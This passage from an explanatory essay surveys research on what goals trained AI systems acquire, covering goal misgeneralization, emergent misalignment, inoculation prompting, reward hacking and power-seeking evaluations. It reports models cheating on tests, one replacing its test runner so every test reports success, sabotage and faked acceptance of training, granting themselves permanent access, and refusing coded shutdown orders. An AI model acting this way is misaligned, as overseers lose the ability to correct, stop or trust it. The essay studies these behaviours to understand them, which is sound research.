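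Their remedy is to reset the reference policy repeatedly, so the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original one. Developers had already adopted resets for practical reasons. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty comes to dominate. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long runs in which progress stopped or scores on programming problems suddenly dropped. Resetting the reference policy and the optimizer's stored state made further training effective.

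Resets let a model move much further from where it began, but they don't change the relative probabilities of actions with equal rewards. If each round solves the penalized problem exactly, it multiplies the probability of each action by e^(rᵢ/β) and rescales the results. After n rounds, the probabilities are proportional to qᵢ e^(n·rᵢ/β), so if A and B have equal rewards, A is still three times as likely as B.

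An entropy bonus removes the starting policy from the formula, but it is hard to use on whole responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens. The bonus rewards spreading probability over all of them, so if only two are correct, τ must be below about 0.0009 for the best policy under the bonus to answer correctly even half the time. With a larger τ, that policy would produce mostly random text.

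Answers that a language model almost never gives are also hard to find by exploring from that model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied this in a simplified model that writes a response token by token from fixed features. If the model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of answers that training must check grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the model is hardly more likely than a random guesser to give the correct answer, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Rewarding each correct step avoids this exponential growth, because the model can learn without first producing a complete correct answer by chance.

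More exploration can also bring the agent to situations that earlier training left out. If some episodes begin at Start and accepting shutdown there earns more than continuing, the reward breaks the tie in favor of shutdown. If both choices earn the same, the agent's preference at Start still depends on the initial model and the algorithm, however often it visits that state.

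## What trained systems have turned out to pursue

Researchers can put a trained system in situations its training left out and see what it does. The earliest clear results come from small game-playing agents, because experimenters controlled everything those agents encountered in training.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

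A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the coin mattered little. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, while a program that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Agents went for the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues moved it in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

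If training picked uniformly at random from the goals compatible with it, we would expect neither result. As with the cheese-seeking mouse, this assumption predicts that the agent would go to an arbitrary spot in a new level. Adding unusual levels to the training set shouldn't help, because the test levels would still be new. The assumption does better if we allow only two goals, the coin and the end of the level. It then correctly predicts that training on unusual levels favours the coin, but it also predicts that half the agents trained on ordinary levels would go for the coin, and they consistently ran right.

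Weighting goals by simplicity can explain why the agents ran right, since they could do that without recognizing a coin, but the explanation is not entirely convincing because a coin is also a simple target. A better test would use a preference already seen in other systems. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents went to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time, which matches the preference for colour over shape that Hubinger described in image classifiers.

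The reward at stake only partly explains the effect of the unusual levels, which made up 2 per cent of training. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in 55 per cent of those levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9 per cent, of the available reward. Running right was therefore still nearly optimal, yet training moved agents away from it. In a maze where the cheese was always in a region near the top-right corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until that region was quite large. The share of unusual examples is therefore not enough to predict when an agent will drop a wrong goal.

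Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin in CoinRun, but the agents learned a different goal that was hard to identify. When agents were allowed to pass through the wall at the end of a level, those that reached it ran straight through in all 114 cases. But the critic's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. A single training run had produced one proxy for the coin in the agent's actions and another in its estimates, so it is unclear which a count of goals should include.

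In another of their experiments, which is relevant to resource-seeking, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Keys had been scarce and valuable in training, which is enough to explain the habit. This explanation fits Krakovna's informal argument that power-seeking correlates with what training reinforces, and it doesn't depend on how many goals would favour having keys.

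### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant answering simple programming requests with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

At least two kinds of model would fit such data. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, while the other behaves badly in general. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner (not the Turner of the power-seeking theorems) and colleagues compared these solutions directly. They found the general one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

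A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the tendency to give bad answers is *a* + *b* on programming questions and *a* on everything else. Both weights start at 0, and the training data require a total of 1 on programming questions. The narrow solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Gradient descent instead raises both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each, so half of the bad tendency spreads to every other topic. This solution is also more efficient, since its squared weights add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The narrow solution is less stable too. If training starts there and the data require a total of 2, it ends at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, which is no longer narrow. To keep *a* at 0, training would have to include good answers on other topics.

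Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the bad advice more closely behaved worse elsewhere. Some runs fitted the advice more closely than others and still behaved better elsewhere, but with at least 200 test questions, the largest advantage was 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. However, changing the schedule is a mild intervention, and all the runs may have ended in the same low-loss region.

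The starting model also mattered. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activations from before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would get harmful answers afterward. A uniform count of functions cannot explain this pattern, because it predicts meaningless answers to every new question.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, but that differences in response length largely explained this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with another judge or threshold. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment after training on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions, though less than after training on the least popular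 ones. Part of the effect may therefore come from models losing their earlier safety training rather than learning to behave badly.

### The same answers in a different context

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed what models learned from the same answers by adding an instruction to the training examples. They first trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

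The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers trained models on insecure code preceded by an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil. When tested without that instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. For a trait that is either present or absent, training pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already shows it. If a model would initially answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent of the time with it, the instruction reduces the initial value of 1 − *p* from 0.99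 to 0.05.

One experiment supports this explanation. The researchers taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters. An instruction that relied on this association suppressed the learning of capitals only after the model had learned the association. But telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out broad misalignment, which Tan and colleagues were unable to explain fully.

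Counting only the goals that fit the recorded answers would miss the effect of the instruction. If the count included the instruction as part of the situation, predicting how the model behaves without it would still require weighting the goals, and those weights depend on what the model already associates with the instruction's words.

### Models that learned to cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that broad misalignment can also follow from reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. They told models about ways to cheat on programming tests, in prompts or through invented documents, then trained them on Anthropic's own programming tasks, where those methods earned reward. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to accept their training. Preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training and using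 inoculation prompts each reduced the misalignment.

Two groups repeated parts of this work with openly available models. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed the original method as closely as they could in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov let models discover the reward hacks for themselves in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

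| Experiment | How models learned about the tricks | Misalignment outside the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompts | Strong on all the tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents, prompts or both | About 2 to 15 per cent overall in the most affected models, and up to 71 per cent on one test |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Trial and error | Almost none |

In the last experiment, the two models studied cheated often and inventively. GPT-OSS 120b, an openly available OpenAI model, sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Cheating for reward did not make either model generally misaligned. Both were capable of it, since they became generally misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on written examples of bad behaviour.

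Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general desire for reward. In one maze task, a model could have found and exploited the file that computed its reward, but it often didn't look for it. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too focused on programming. Documents about cheating may also be part of the explanation, since training on them increased misalignment in two of the four models that Golechha and colleagues studied, even before any reinforcement learning.

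### Two accounts that start from training

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), the AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris start from what training rewards. They call any computation in a model that influences its actions a "cognitive pattern". A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. Its final influence also depends on an implicit prior, which covers everything apart from this selection, including habits from pretraining. They compare selection to the evidence in Bayes' rule, and the implicit prior to the rule's prior.

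In a simplified version of training, three kinds of motivation do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else that directly leads training to strengthen it.
- A schemer wants something that its later influence would help bring about, such as more paperclips.
- A patchwork of narrow drives earns full reward because each drive works in the situations where it is active.

If the reward is flawed, a model that pursues what the developers intended earns less reward than any of these three kinds. The three tie, so which one training selects depends on the prior, and the counting argument becomes relevant again. Mallen and Shlegeris list the large number of possible long-term goals as a consideration in favour of schemers. But a patchwork needs less computation, and a schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may come to want reward for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris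 don't say how much weight the counting argument deserves.

One acknowledged limit of the account is that the order of events in training can matter. A model caught cheating early may never try a subtler cheat that would have received more reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out how a model's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

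Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from pretraining instead. To predict text, a language model learns to imitate many real and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the example's answer in that situation.

Bayes' rule again shows how this would work. Suppose the odds are 49 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and that a helpful character writes insecure code unasked 5 per cent of the time and a malicious one 50 per cent. Each example of unrequested insecure code then divides the odds by ten, so after three examples the probability that the Assistant is malicious is about 95 per cent. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters are equally likely to provide it, the odds don't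 change. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way, comparing it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active when training causes emergent misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and researchers could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting it. In another study, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse. This is good evidence that ideas learned in pretraining affect how models generalize from later training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether a model could have aims separate from those of the character it presents.

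In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model keeps its trained character when reward conflicts with it. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for cheating on programming tasks. The models with this character training still learned to cheat on those tasks, but they continued to cheat less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike the ones that had rewarded cheating.

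The persona account explains Yudelson and Ivanov's results less well. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" before tampering with a test, which sounds like a dishonest character, but its behaviour outside such tasks hardly changed. This may be partly because reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model than imitation does.

### How often models seek power

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured power-seeking in ordinary computer administration. They gave seven language models control of a test computer and ten tasks in a row, such as setting up a server. The tasks didn't require extra power, but the models could take it, for example by giving themselves permanent access. Across 2,800 tasks, the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. To check their detection method, they told one model to gain privileges and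 resist termination, and the method flagged every run.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but much of what the method flagged looked like confusion. The model had access to the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without being asked. In some runs, the researchers warned models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded by trying to stay in operation through more of its assigned work. It went back to repair failed tasks and openly gave the threat as its reason.

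Azarm and colleagues recorded refusals to stop separately. In some runs, they sent the model a message with an agreed code, ordering it to abandon its work because of a security problem. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 per cent. Both said they doubted that the order was genuine. In the theorems, an agent avoids shutdown if its actions keep it running, whatever its reasons, so these refusals are arguably more relevant than the low headline rates. But the models' explanations suggest a habit of distrusting suspicious messages, which could come from training against manipulation. A model could have that habit without having a goal that staying on would serve.

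Other tests put models under more pressure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies and finds that they provide weak evidence of self-preservation. Both studies used artificial crises and strongly emphasized the model's goal. In one, a harmful action was the only way to protect the goal, so a model might have taken it simply to solve the problem it had been set.

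In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models. They combined scores for misaligned motives, dangerous abilities and evading monitors. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often models did harm undetected in longer simulations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini failed more often. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason before answering showed stronger misaligned motives than versions that answer directly. Ability alone therefore doesn't determine how a model behaves, as one would expect if details of training matter.

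### Goals in the prompt and goals from training

Most of these tests give the model a goal in its prompt, whereas the dispute about counting concerns goals that models acquire in training. Suppose researchers pick Shutdown, A, B or C at random and tell a model in the six-state environment to go there. A perfectly obedient model will go to A, B or C rather than Shutdown three times in four, which is the same majority as in the theorems, but only because it follows instructions.

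Experiments of this kind test whether the prompt can retarget a model, so they are relevant to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, with the instruction in place of the reward function. If a model gathers resources under most instructions, including ones that don't mention resources, the theorem's reasoning applies to it in practice. But the experimenters chose the instructions, so the result can't show which goals training tends to produce.

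To test a learned goal, researchers would need a situation where the instructions favour neither choice. For example, they could tell a model that its task is finished and that shutting down and remaining idle are equally acceptable. They would also need to vary the wording, since a model might choose whichever option sounds more like what an assistant should do. The low rates in SysAdmin don't settle this either, because each model had a task it could finish without extra power.

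### Observations that would favour each view

Different results in such tests would favour different accounts.

| Account | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Uniform draw from compatible goals | Models avoid shutdown more often as the number of alternatives grows, however often they accepted it in training |
| Weighting by simplicity or volume | A new architecture or initialization changes behaviour in the direction predicted from untrained networks, with the same data |
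| Behavioural selection | Models keep whatever earned reward, and how the training examples describe it makes little difference |
| Persona selection | Describing the same rewarded actions differently changes behaviour in unrelated situations |

In CoinRun, a few unusual training levels changed what agents did in new levels, which is evidence against treating training as a uniform random draw. Results from inoculation prompting directly support persona selection, but mainly for models that learn from written examples.

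Yudelson and Ivanov tried something like the reverse of inoculation during reinforcement learning. They told models that cheating was evil and absolutely forbidden, but kept rewarding it. If the persona account applied here, models that cheated anyway should have become more broadly misaligned. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, but behaviour on the other tests hardly changed. In the run they describe, the warnings began only after the model had learned to cheat and lasted about 50 training steps, so a model that saw them from the start might have learned something different.
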